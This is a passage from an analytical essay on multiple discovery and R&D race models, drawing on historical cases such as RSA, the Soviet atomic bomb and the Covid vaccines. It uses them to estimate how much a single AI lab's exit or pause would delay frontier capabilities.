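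The assumption of constant risk looks especially weak in mathematics, where two people sometimes solve a problem at about the same time after it has been open for decades. Lipton and Regan (2011), in *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?*, tried to explain this with a model in which proofs arrive at random and a theorem never gets easier. They allowed a year for news of the first proof to spread. Five famous pairs of proofs came an average of roughly 25 years after the problem was clearly posed. If a proof arrives every 25 years on average, the chance of a second within a year of the first is about 4%. But Lipton thought the real share of coincidences among the big results he knew was higher.

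The mathematician Timothy Gowers replied in the comments that it was "obviously wrong" to treat different people's proofs as independent events. Problems usually become approachable because someone has found a new tool, which makes them easier for everybody at once. Another commenter gave an example from 1984, when four groups announced, within a few days of each other, the same new way of telling knots apart. The groups had worked independently, but recent work by Vaughan Jones had inspired all of them.

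If Gowers is right, a single yearly rate understates how replaceable people are once the tool exists and overstates it before then.

### Attempts that left no trace

Merton warned, in effect, that a discovery may stop being inevitable if fewer people work on it because this lowers $\mu$, the average number of successes. $\mu$ is the number of attempts multiplied by each one's chance of success, but historians usually know only the successes. Two successes might come from two teams that were both almost certain to succeed, or from forty teams with a 5% chance each. If funders halved the field, the remaining team in the first case would still be almost certain to succeed, but in the second case the chance of at least one success would drop from 87% to 64%.

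We rarely know both how many people tried to solve a problem and how many succeeded, but we do for one that the cognitive psychologist Herbert Simon posed to colleagues over lunch. Simonton retells the story in *Creativity in Science*. Simon told eight good applied mathematicians about some data that followed a straight line at small values and an exponential curve at large ones, and asked for a smooth function to fit the whole range. Within minutes, five of the eight found Max Planck's formula for the radiation from a hot body, which had helped Planck win a Nobel Prize.

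If each attempt has a five-in-eight chance of success, the probability that at least one of seven others succeeds is 99.9%. This shows that the formula was easy to find once somebody had posed the question that way. Planck would have been harder to replace than the calculation suggests, because Simon had already posed the question for his colleagues, and they may also have seen similar functions before.

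Merton used the idea of unseen attempts to argue against the view that every discoverer of a multiple except one is superfluous. He thought this view confused two meanings of "redundant", which can mean either more than strictly necessary or safe to do without. Engineers build in redundancy because any one part may fail. Merton wanted to treat research the same way, by asking how many independent efforts it takes before one more hardly improves the odds of a discovery. He admitted he hadn't solved this problem.

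In a simple model, each of $n$ attempts has an independent chance $p$ of success, so the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 30%, the fifth attempt raises that chance by about seven percentage points and the tenth by about one. For a routine problem with $p$ near 100%, even the second attempt adds almost nothing. Merton likewise accepted that duplication may be wasteful on routine problems, but denied that it is wasteful on basic ones.

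He also valued duplicates because scientists sometimes ignore a discovery until someone repeats it. Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations in 1979. According to Whitty, most of it was already in an 1870 book by Camille Jordan that later mathematicians had overlooked.

### Five large contestants

The Poisson formula fits frontier AI poorly because there are only five labs, and removing any one of them changes $\mu$. The formula assumes many competitors, each with such a small chance of success that removing one leaves $\mu$ unchanged.

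With $n$ contestants who each have the same independent chance $p$ of reaching a capability by some date, the number who succeed follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(K=k)=\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

The chance that at least one of the others succeeds is then $1-(1-p)^{n-1}$. If the labs have different chances of success, it is one minus the product of the other labs' chances of failing. In the table, $\mu = np$ for the five labs, so both models have the same average number of successes.

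| Average successes per target ($\mu$) | Multiples among discoveries made (Poisson) | Chance of a backup, large crowd (Poisson) | Chance of a backup, five equal labs (binomial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 39% | 34% |
| 1 | 42% | 63% | 59% |
| 2 | 69% | 86% | 87% |
| 3 | 84% | 95% | 97% |

The two models give similar answers, so using the wrong formula causes little error on its own. Assuming that the labs succeed or fail independently causes much more, because frontier labs use similar methods and chips, and a problem that stops one of them may well stop the rest.

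Suppose five labs each have a 60% chance of reaching some capability by a given date, and one of them is removed. If the labs' outcomes are independent, the probability that the other four all fail is 2.6%. Now suppose there is an even chance of a shared obstacle, such as a chip shortage or a training method that stops improving. Each lab has a 30% chance of success if the obstacle appears and a 90% chance if it doesn't. Each lab's overall chance is still 60%, but the probability that the other four all fail rises to 12%.

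In 8.4 of those 12 percentage points, the missing fifth lab would have failed too. In the other 3.6, it would have succeeded where all the others failed, up from 1.5 in the independent case. Shared obstacles therefore make it much less safe to assume that somebody will succeed, but they make any one lab only slightly more important.

This changes if the missing lab is the one that would have removed the obstacle, as the 2005 breakthrough on prime gaps did for Zhang and Maynard. Suppose a fifth lab is about to publish a method that would give the other four a 97% chance between them of reaching a capability. If the fifth lab disappears before publishing, and there is only an even chance that any of the four would find the method in time, their combined chance falls to about 49%.

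## How much later would the next discoverer have arrived?

Even when a second discoverer is certain to arrive, the wait may be a week or fifty years. In about a fifth of Merton's 264 multiples, the discoveries came within a year of each other, and in about a third they were ten years or more apart, so the typical gap was between one and ten years. In the 85 cases with three or more discoverers, the gap between the first and second may have been much shorter than the gap between the first and last.

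A constant rate of discovery doesn't fit these figures. If a fifth of second discoverers arrive in the first year, and a fifth of those remaining arrive in each later year, only $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, take ten years or more. That is a third of the share Merton found. His list probably combines problems that many people were working on, where the second discovery came soon after the first, with first discoveries that went unnoticed for decades.

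The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner reported in 1983 that the gaps between independent discoveries of the same thing had shortened over time, and connected this to better communication. When news of a discovery travels faster, rivals stop working sooner, which shortens the recorded gaps even if the problems are as hard as ever. The shorter gaps therefore don't show that scientists have become easier to replace.

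The dates are also less certain than they appear. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, notes that Newton developed his calculus several years before Leibniz published, but Leibniz published first. Even their order depends on which date a historian uses. Much of the evidence for early cases comes from people with a stake in who came first. Merton found strenuous fights over priority in 92% of his multiples from before 1700, compared with 33% of those from 1900 to 1950.

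### Why long gaps go unrecorded

Suppose that after a discovery the rest of the field would need five years on average to repeat it, with a constant chance of success, but that everyone hears the news after one year and stops. Only 18% of discoveries would then have a second discoverer on record. If $T$ is the average time the field would really have needed and $c$ is how long the news takes, the average recorded gap is

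$$T-\frac{c}{e^{c/T}-1}$$

With $T=5$ and $c=1$, this is a little under six months. If the field would have needed 20 years instead of 5, the recorded gap is still about six months, but the share of discoveries with a second discoverer falls from 18% to 5%. So when news travels fast, the length of the recorded gaps contains almost no information about how long a replacement would have taken, and the frequency of multiples contains much more.

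Some modern datasets select for short gaps between discoveries. Clancy describes Bikard's twins as published close in time, so a discovery repeated 15 years later would rarely be among them.

The problem is probably worse for inventions than for science. In INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, Bikard points out that several teams can share credit for a scientific discovery, whereas the patent system gives the whole reward to one. A scientist who comes second by a month may still publish, but an inventor in that position has less reason to finish and may leave no record of the work.

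The opposite bias arises when the second discoverer knew of the first, since a copy arrives sooner than an independent discovery would have. Sometimes even the second discoverer can't tell whether the idea was his own. Merton describes a statistician, W. Allen Wallis, who with a co-author numbered the tables in a 1956 textbook by the page they appeared on, then learned that a 1932 handbook had done the same. Wallis was almost certain he had the handbook in his office but couldn't remember ever opening it. These may have been independent inventions 24 years apart, or Wallis may have seen the idea in the handbook and forgotten where it came from.

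It is also hard to tell from near-misses when the next discoverer would have arrived. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895, but Ione recounts that two men in Pennsylvania had made similar pictures six years earlier and filed them away. This suggests that the next person to see such a picture might not have followed it up either, so Röntgen may have been harder to replace than the number of people with the right equipment implies. Observations similar to the one that led Alexander Fleming to penicillin in 1928 had been on record for fifty years.

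### Discoveries that stayed secret

When a discovery is kept secret, as Cavendish's unpublished work was, the time until someone else repeats it is a better measure of replacement time than most, provided that nothing leaked.

| Discovery | First, but unpublished | Next | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-square law of electric force | Cavendish, 1773 | Coulomb, 1785 | 12 years |
| Ohm's law of electric current | Cavendish, 1781 | Ohm, 1827 | 46 years |
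| Evolution by natural selection | Darwin, 1838 | Wallace, 1858 | 20 years |
| RSA encryption | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 4 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers | IBM, 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | 16 years |

Clifford Cocks worked for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which did not reveal his method until 1997. IBM's researchers found their attack while designing a cipher and kept quiet about it at the request of the US National Security Agency.

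These gaps are much longer than the week or month people tend to imagine when they hear that somebody else was working on the same thing. But five famous cases aren't a representative sample. People remember someone who kept a discovery secret mainly because the discovery later became important, which usually requires that someone repeated it, so the table omits secrets that nobody found again. It also omits secrets that rivals matched within weeks, because those make less interesting stories.

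The delays in the two cryptographic cases differ by a factor of four, although both cases are from the same field and almost the same year. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman publicly described what a system like RSA would have to do, and the three inventors of RSA set out to find one. Nobody had publicly posed the problem that IBM had solved. This supports the earlier point about Planck's formula that people can replace a discoverer quickly once they know what they are looking for.

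### Communities that lost touch

Wars and closed borders have the same effect as secrecy on a much larger scale. In the simplest Cold War example, Levin published his result in 1973, two years after Cook, without having built on Cook's work. Ione cites evidence that Russian researchers reported carbon nanotubes in the 1950s, some forty years before the IBM and NEC groups that usually get the credit, though that attribution is controversial.

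Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger provide systematic evidence from the First World War. Besides comparing the titles of papers, they measured how the break between the two sides affected scientists' work. They compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. After 1914, the first group fell behind in publishing in top journals, doing the kind of work that attracts Nobel nominations, and introducing new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents. The effect was about twice as large for scientists who had depended on the top 1% of research as for those who had depended on the top 3%.

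If scientists could quickly have rediscovered what their colleagues abroad were finding, losing access to those findings would have done little harm to their own work. The study is therefore evidence that the best work is slow to replace, at least during the years of separation. But it doesn't give the delay in years for any particular discovery. The war also cut scientists off from half of the scientific world at once, including its conferences and letters, so the effect of losing one group would be much smaller.

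Soviet and American mathematics developed separately for decades and grew strong in different areas. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand of its mathematicians emigrated, many of them to the United States. In 2012, George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped most with Soviet work became less productive. They were more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write a highly influential paper. The newcomers roughly made up for the lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output greatly increased.

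One explanation is that the Soviets had already proved what the Americans would have gone on to prove, which would make the two groups good substitutes. But Americans could also have lost out to better-qualified rivals for a limited number of mathematics jobs and journal pages, without any theorems being duplicated. I think the second explanation accounts for a good deal of the result, because competition for jobs is the most direct reason for someone to move to a weaker department. The study is therefore better evidence about who gets to do mathematics than about how soon the Americans would have reached Soviet results by themselves. Diaconis's problem, still unsolved in America after 20 years, suggests that in some areas they would have taken a long time.

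### How long inventions were possible before anyone made them

Another approach, which doesn't require a second discoverer, is to estimate how long an invention had been feasible before somebody made it. An invention that many capable people are looking for should appear soon after it becomes possible. If it could have been made a century earlier, few people were looking, and the next inventor might also have taken a long time.

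*When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, from Roots of Progress, argues that delays in invention need explaining only when they are abnormally long. Its author had earlier asked why the world waited so long for the bicycle, the cotton gin and the threshing machine. Those cases were chosen because the wait seemed odd, so they can't show how long inventions are usually delayed.

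In May 2026, Potter attempted a broader count by having Claude Opus 4.7 estimate how much earlier each of 166 inventions could have been made. The estimated "straightforward" gap was ten years or less for more than half of the inventions, and for 75% of those made after 1900.

These figures give a rough guide to replacement time. If a feasible invention has the same chance of appearing each year, and many people are trying to make it, the average wait for the next inventor is about as long as the average wait for the first. On that assumption, most twentieth-century inventors brought their inventions forward by about a decade at most. The estimated wait is probably too long for fast-growing fields, where more people would have been trying each year, and it is too short where the inventor was one of only two or three people trying.

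I would not put much weight on the exact percentages, because they depend on a model's judgement about things that never happened. The model's estimates are informed by the actual date of each invention and presumably by the standard histories, which tend to explain why an invention came when it did. This could make the estimated gaps too short. The gaps could also be too long, because a finished design looks simple in hindsight and the estimates may not account for a tolerance or a material that earlier workshops couldn't manage. Checking the estimates with historians would catch factual errors about when a component became available, but it would be less useful against hindsight, which historians share. The difference between the centuries is more believable than the percentages themselves, because an error that affected all the estimates equally would not produce it.

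### Two vaccines a week apart

The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the Covid-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 11 December 2020, and Moderna's on 18 December. If Pfizer and BioNTech had dropped out and Moderna had carried on unchanged, the first American authorisation would have come seven days later.

The order in which Pfizer and Moderna reported their results was partly luck. Both companies began their final trials on 27 July. Moderna slowed its recruitment in September to enrol more volunteers from minority groups, and Pfizer skipped a planned early analysis of its results. Either decision could have moved the date of a company's results by more than a week, so the small gap between them mainly shows that the two were about equally far along.

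The two companies finished close together partly because they started from the same research. Chinese scientists had released the virus's genetic sequence in January. Both vaccines used messenger RNA with a chemical modification that Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had developed years earlier, and both used a version of the virus's spike protein that government and university scientists had learned to hold in shape. The seven-day gap therefore shows only how much delay losing one company near the end would have caused. Losing Karikó and Weissman in 2005 could have set back both companies.

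Without Pfizer and Moderna, the first Covid-19 vaccine authorised in America would have been Johnson & Johnson's, on 27 February 2021, 78 days after Pfizer's. It used a different technology, so trouble with messenger RNA would not have stopped it. Britain had already authorised another vaccine, from Oxford and AstraZeneca, on 30 December 2020.

The date of the first authorisation also doesn't account for supply. The United States had initially ordered 100 million doses from each of the two leaders. Losing one of them would have delayed the first injection by only a week, but it would have removed about half of the early doses, and many people would have waited months longer. When a technology is scarce at first, losing one developer can therefore do a lot of harm even if the next one arrives soon after.

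### The Soviet atomic bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks later. That gap does not measure how long the Soviet Union would have needed to build a bomb independently.

The Soviet device tested in 1949 was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed the design to Soviet intelligence. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Soviet designers had set aside a lighter and more powerful design of their own to copy the American one. They tested their own design in September 1951, two years after the copy, which is consistent with Holloway's estimate. Adding that estimate to the observed gap of four years gives five or six years.

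That figure still reflects the help the Soviet Union got from the American example. Soviet physicists had been working on a bomb since 1943, but on a small scale. Stalin ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima had shown that a bomb would work. The American government also published an official account of how it had organised the project, including which methods of making fissile material had succeeded. Even American secrecy had helped the physicist Georgy Flerov infer that a weapons project was under way. He wrote to Stalin in 1942 that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from Western journals.

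Nobody can say how many years to add for all this. A Soviet government recovering from the war might have waited a long time before spending so much on an unproven weapon. But the project was also seriously held back by a shortage of uranium, which espionage could not fix, and this limits how much time the spying could have saved. The CIA misjudged the gap at the time. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, it thought the most probable date was mid-1953.

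Britain might have been next, rather than the Soviet Union. A British committee concluded in 1941 that a uranium bomb was feasible, and Britain then put its effort into the American project. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952, built by a team that included veterans of Los Alamos. Without an American project to join, British scientists would not have gained that experience, but they might have started their own programme years earlier if Britain could have found the money during the war.

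## How much time is lost when one contestant leaves a race?

The runner-up's success date is known for the Covid vaccines, but an estimate for a capability that no lab has reached yet has to average over which lab might come first and by how much. The simplest estimate assumes that the rivals' effort doesn't change, so each remaining lab succeeds on the same date as it would have if no lab had left.

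### Constant hazard rates

A lab's hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that it succeeds, given that it hasn't already. If lab $i$ has a constant hazard rate $h_i$, the probability that it has not succeeded by time $t$ is $e^{-h_i t}$. Its waiting time follows an exponential distribution with an average of $1/h_i$. A lab with a hazard rate of 0.2 per year would need five years on average.

If the labs succeed or fail independently, the probability that none of them has succeeded by time $t$ is the product of the separate probabilities:

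$$e^{-h_1t}\times e^{-h_2t}\times\cdots\times e^{-h_nt}=e^{-\Lambda t},\qquad \Lambda=h_1+h_2+\cdots+h_n$$

The whole field therefore behaves like a single lab with hazard rate $\Lambda$, and the expected wait for the first success is $1/\Lambda$. Lab $i$ comes first with probability $h_i/\Lambda$, which is its share $s$ of the total hazard. Loury (1979) used this set-up in *Market Structure And Innovation* to study how rivalry affects research spending.

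Removing the lab leaves a total hazard of $(1-s)\Lambda$, so the expected delay is

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)\Lambda}-\frac{1}{\Lambda}=\frac{s}{(1-s)\Lambda}=s\times\frac{1}{(1-s)\Lambda}$$

The last expression is the lab's chance of winning multiplied by the expected further wait for one of the others to finish, since removing the lab changes the date only if it would have won. That wait is as long as if the others were just starting, because exponential waiting times are "memoryless". The textbook chapter *Exponential Distributions* explains that the time already waited doesn't change the distribution of the remaining wait.

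Suppose five equal labs are racing and the expected wait is 12 months. Each lab has a 20% chance of coming first, and the other four would need 15 months on average without it. Losing one lab therefore adds 20% of 15 months, or 3 months, to the expected wait.

Four times out of five, no time is lost. The rest of the time, the loss averages 15 months, but half of those losses are shorter than about 10 months and some are much longer. The actual loss will therefore rarely be close to the overall average of 3 months. The overall chance of losing more than a year is 9%.

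Removing a lab with 40% of the hazard adds 8 months to the expected time, because the lab has a 40% chance of winning and, when it wins, the others would have needed another 20 months on average. This is more than twice the delay from removing a lab with 20%, since the larger lab wins twice as often and the labs that remain without it are slower. Removing two of the five equal labs also adds 8 months, because only the total share removed matters. Removing three adds 18 months, and removing four adds 48, because the last lab would need five years on average.

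If any one of those four labs left, the delay would be only 3 months. These separate delays add up to a year, but if all four left, the delay would be four years, so judging a joint pause by looking at each lab separately can be misleading. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that if one AI company pauses while the rest continue, the world is "no safer". As a claim about timing, this is too strong even when the rivals carry on at full effort, though the expected effect of one departure may be small.

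### When past work counts

*A Dynamic Game of R and D* (Reinganum, 1982) uses the exponential distribution to represent a very "diffuse" belief about where success lies, meaning that each addition to knowledge is as likely as any other to be the one that works. This assumption suits a search with nothing to guide it better than it suits frontier AI, because much of an AI lab's progress comes from computing power, data and engineering that it has built up over time.

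Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, lets past work count by making the hazard rate depend on both current effort $u$ and accumulated knowledge $z$:

$$h=au+bz^{\psi}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ determine how much each contributes, and $\psi$ determines whether knowledge has increasing or diminishing returns. If $b=0$, the model is memoryless again. If instead $a=0$, $\psi=1$, and knowledge grows steadily and never fades, each lab's hazard rate rises in proportion to the time it has been working.

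In that case the expected wait for the first of $n$ equal labs is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the expected wait is 12 months with five labs that start together, it is 13.4 months with four, so losing one adds 1.4 months instead of 3. The delay is shorter because the other labs have also been accumulating knowledge, so by the time one succeeds, the rest are closer to success than when they began.

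### When the labs' dates cluster

Labs may also finish close together because they depend on the same methods and chips. No lab can reach a capability much before those inputs exist, and several may reach it soon afterwards.

One rule covers all of these cases. If $t_1$ is the first lab's date and $t_2$ the second's, removing one of $n$ labs at random delays the first success by an average of

$$\frac{1}{n}\,E[t_2-t_1]$$

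where $E$ means the expected value and $1/n$ is the chance of removing the winner. The rule holds for any pattern of dates, whether or not the labs are independent, as long as the removal doesn't affect the other labs' dates. In the constant-hazard example, the expected gap between first and second is 15 months, and a fifth of that is 3 months.

Now suppose that five labs' dates are spread around a common date according to a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 6 months. About two-thirds of the time, a given lab's date falls within 6 months of the common date. A formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the expected position of the earliest of $n$ such dates. Measured in standard deviations before the common date, it is

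$$n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ the probability of a value below $x$. With five labs this is 1.163, so the first lab is expected to arrive 6.98 months before the common date. With four labs it is 1.029, or 6.18 months. Removing one at random therefore costs 0.8 months.

The gap between first and second gives the same answer. The second of the five labs is expected to arrive 2.97 months before the common date, which is 4.0 months after the first. One-fifth of that gap is 0.8 months. If the standard deviation were a year instead of 6 months, both the 4.0 and the 0.8 would double.

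| Labs removed at random from five equal labs | Constant hazard rates | Hazard rates that rise with time | Clustered dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 months | 1.4 months | 0.8 months |
| Two | 8 months | 3.5 months | 1.9 months |
| Three | 18 months | 7.0 months | 3.6 months |
| Four | 48 months | 14.8 months | 7.0 months |

The columns of delays differ partly because of their assumptions. The first two assume an expected wait of 12 months with all five labs, and the last assumes a standard deviation of 6 months. With constant hazard rates and an expected wait of one year for the first lab to finish, each lab's own waiting time has a standard deviation of five years, ten times the 6 months assumed in the clustered case.

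In the clustered calculation, the delay from losing a lab doesn't depend on the common date. A forecaster might have no idea whether a capability is two years away or ten, and still expect to lose less than a month if one lab leaves. For example, if each lab's date has a standard deviation of three years, and the part specific to the lab has a standard deviation of six months, the shared part accounts for 97% of the variance but doesn't affect the delay. With constant hazard rates, by contrast, losing one of five equal labs always adds a quarter to the expected wait, which is two and a half years for a capability expected in ten years.

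The expected delay therefore depends on what is holding a distant capability back. If all the labs are waiting for more computing power, the dates when they reach the capability should cluster. If it requires an unexpected idea, one lab might be years ahead of the next, and constant hazard rates are probably the better model. Even a modest chance of needing such an idea matters. For example, if the constant-hazard figure of 3 months has a 20% chance of being right and the clustered figure of 0.8 months has an 80% chance, the average delay is 1.2 months, and almost half of it comes from the less likely case.

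### Losing a known leader

So far we have assumed that each lab's chance of winning is fixed, and is either the same for every lab or depends only on the lab's size. In practice, some labs are visibly ahead. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues point out that a contest in which past work doesn't count isn't really a race, because no firm can ever pull ahead.

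Multistage models divide the work into steps that a firm must complete in order, so one firm can be ahead of another. Grossman and Shapiro's *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1985) models two firms that must complete research and then development, and each can see whether the other has finished research. The time needed for each stage is still random and memoryless, but a firm that has finished research has only development left. The firm behind can still catch up and win. Much of this literature is about how leaders and followers adjust their effort, but a lead affects the race even when effort is fixed.

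Suppose that five labs each need 24 months on average to complete a stage, and that one of them, the leader, has already completed the first. With $h$ as the hazard rate per stage, the probability that the leader hasn't finished by time $t$ is $e^{-ht}$. A follower still has two stages to complete, so its probability is $(1+ht)e^{-ht}$. The expected wait for the first success is the integral of the probability that nobody has finished:

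$$\int_0^\infty e^{-ht}\left[(1+ht)e^{-ht}\right]^4dt\approx\frac{0.50}{h}$$

With $1/h$ equal to 24 months, this comes to 12 months. Without the leader, the first factor disappears and the integral is about $0.80/h$, or 19.3 months. Losing the leader therefore adds 7.3 months. Losing a follower adds 1.3 months, and losing a lab at random adds 2.5.

| Lab removed | Chance it would have come first | Average loss if it would have | Expected delay |
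|---|---|---|---|
| The leader | 50% | 14.5 months | 7.3 months |
| One follower | 12% | 10.1 months | 1.3 months |
| A lab at random | 20% | 12.3 months | 2.5 months |

On average, more time is lost when the leader leaves than when a follower does, mostly because the leader is more likely to have won. Even when the lab that leaves would have won, the wait for another lab to finish is longer if it was the leader, because only followers remain. If it was a follower, the leader is still in the race.

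Even so, the delay from losing a leader can be shorter than its lead. In the clustered example, suppose one lab's expected date is 6 months before the common expected date of the other four, and every lab still has a standard deviation of 6 months. Removing the leader then causes an expected delay of only about 2.8 months, because the earliest of the other four is also expected to finish about 6 months before their common date, so one of them beats the leader about half the time.

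Observers can also misjudge who will win. In 1998, when the company Celera Genomics entered the race to sequence the human genome, the publicly funded Human Genome Project was well ahead. Doraszelski recounts that Celera still completed a draft first, in 2000.

The time lost can also be longer than the leader's lead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, assumes that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had paused. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reports similar figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, but thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's frontier stopped advancing.

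These are assumptions and judgements about cases that haven't happened, but the two numbers are compatible. A six-month lag means the follower is where the leader was six months ago. If the follower moves at half the leader's speed, it needs a year to cover what the leader covered in six months. The capability the leader was about to reach would then arrive at least a year late. A follower's speed can also change. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to under six after both sides have observed a two-year pause.

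### What the fixed dates leave out

All of these figures assume that a lab's departure has no effect on when the others succeed. When labs can copy each other, a departure can speed the others up or slow them down, as the two-stage example shows. If the leader had stayed and its first-stage result had leaked at once, all five labs would have been in the second stage, and the first success would have come after 4.8 months on average. If the leader instead disappears before anything leaks, the others need 19.3 months. The loss is then 14.5 months, twice the earlier figure.

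But a leader that would otherwise have kept its result secret might publish it when it leaves. Four labs would then be in the second stage, and the expected wait for the capability would be 6 months, compared with 12 if the leader had stayed. Grossman and Shapiro consider a less drastic version, in which a leader licenses its intermediate result to the follower and both continue.

Staff and equipment may also move to rivals. If the remaining labs recover a fraction $f$ of the departing lab's hazard, the share that the field actually loses is $s(1-f)$, and the expected delay with constant hazard rates becomes

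$$\frac{s(1-f)}{\left[1-s(1-f)\right]\Lambda}$$

Suppose five equal labs are racing and the expected wait for the first success is a year. If one lab leaves, the expected delay is 3 months. If the remaining labs recover half of its hazard (its chance of succeeding per unit of time), the delay falls to 1.3 months. A rival that takes over half of the departed lab's chips and researchers may recover less than half of its hazard, because the extra resources may duplicate what the rival already has.

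There is a lot of equipment to reassign. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them for years ahead. If Anthropic paused but kept that capacity, $f$ would be close to zero.

The remaining labs may also change how hard they work. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three equal labs that each spend half of their computing power on capability research and all finish after 18 months. If effort stayed fixed, removing one lab would cause no delay, because the other two would still finish on the same date. But when one lab cuts its research almost to zero, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power. Gan's formula for arrival dates then implies that they finish after about 20 months.

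That two-month delay comes entirely from the rivals' response. It is small partly because the model assumes that research has diminishing returns and that computing power doubles every six months, so even halving research from 50% to 25% moves the date only from 18 months to 22.1 months. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, and different inputs can reverse the rivals' response. When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize for commercial leadership is large enough compared with what each lab keeps whether it wins or loses. If the prize is smaller, they speed up.

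## Do the remaining contestants speed up or slow down?

When one lab leaves the race, the others may slow down because they face less competition, or speed up because they have a better chance of winning. Gan's model can produce either response, and so can models in the older economic literature. Two papers from 1979 and 1980 started from almost the same equations and reached opposite conclusions.

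### Paying up front or paying as you go

Both papers describe identical firms racing for a prize worth $V$, which goes to the first to finish. A firm that spends $x$ on research has a hazard rate of $h(x)$. Its rivals' hazard rates add up to $a$, and $r$ is the rate at which firms discount the future. In Loury's model each firm pays its whole research cost at the start, so it chooses $x$ to maximise

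$$\frac{Vh(x)}{a+r+h(x)}-x$$

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed only the cost. In their version $x$ is a rate of spending that continues until somebody wins, and $F$ is a fixed cost of entry:

$$\frac{Vh(x)-x}{a+r+h(x)}-F$$

With fewer rivals, each remaining firm invests more in Loury's model and less in Lee and Wilde's.

To see why, suppose that discounting is negligible and that one of five equal labs leaves. Each remaining lab's chance of winning rises from 20% to 25%. Extra speed also becomes more useful, because a lab that raises its hazard rate by 1% now adds 0.19 percentage points to its chance of winning, up from 0.16. In Loury's model, that extra speed still costs the same, so each lab buys more of it.

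In Lee and Wilde's model, if a rival left and nobody altered their effort, the expected length of the race would rise from 12 months to 15, so any given rate of spending would cost a quarter more in total. This extra cost outweighs the better odds of winning. A firm hurries because winning now is worth more than staying in the race. When a rival leaves, staying in the race becomes worth more, so the firm has less reason to hurry.

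The size of the response depends on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. The table assumes that a lab must quadruple its spending to double its hazard rate, and that the expected wait with all five labs is 12 months.

| Labs that leave, out of five | Added wait, Loury | Added wait, effort fixed | Added wait, Lee and Wilde |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.9 months | 3 months | 3.6 months |
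| Two | 5.0 months | 8 months | 10.2 months |
| Three | 12 months | 18 months | 28 months |

When one firm leaves, each of the others raises its hazard rate by 8% in Loury's model and lowers it by 4% in Lee and Wilde's. Even in Loury's model, the remaining firms make up only part of the loss, so the first success comes later. Loury proved this for the general case, provided that a small increase in one firm's research causes only a small drop in the others'.

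Both papers compare industries that have different numbers of firms from the beginning, which is not quite the same as a firm leaving partway through. Firms in Loury's model pay for all their research up front. If a lab left after its rivals had done so, they could not respond, and the delay would be the 3 months in the middle column. Loury's more optimistic figure applies only if the rivals learn of the departure before they commit their money.

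In theory, the remaining firms could also fully replace the research of a firm that leaves. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, describe conditions under which total research doesn't depend on how many firms there are. Suppose each firm can run as many parallel projects as it likes, and competition wipes out the profit if two firms succeed. An extra project then pays only if every other project fails, no matter who owns the others. Firms keep adding projects until the industry has so many that one more isn't worth its cost. If a firm leaves, the others start enough projects to replace the ones it was running, so its departure causes no delay. AI labs are unlikely to manage this soon after a rival leaves, because they would need chips and researchers that may not be available. It becomes more plausible if the departing lab's chips and staff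 come onto the market.

### When second place also pays

In the first two models, the loser earns nothing. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) uses a model of two firms with continuing costs, like Lee and Wilde's, but the loser can earn something by imitating the winner. Each firm works harder when its rival does if the loser's payoff is worth less than staying in the race. If the payoff is worth more, each firm eases off when its rival works harder, because it can wait for the rival to finish and copy the result.

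Doraszelski gives a numerical example of each case. In the first, the winner gets 0.23 (the units are arbitrary), the loser gets nothing, and the expected wait is three years. His equations imply that if one firm left, the other would cut its effort by about a third. The expected wait would rise to about nine years, compared with six if the remaining firm kept up its effort.

In the second example, imitation is free and immediate, so both firms get 0.23 whoever wins. Each puts in less than half as much effort as before, and the expected wait is about seven years. If one firm left, the other could no longer copy it and would raise its own effort by about half. The expected wait would again be about nine years, compared with nearly fourteen if the remaining firm's effort stayed the same.

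How good does second place have to be before a rival's departure makes the others work harder? The answer follows from the same equations. The response changes sign when being beaten is worth exactly as much as having the field to oneself. With Doraszelski's cost function, this happens when the loser gets the following share of the winner's prize:

$$\frac{1}{1+2rT}$$

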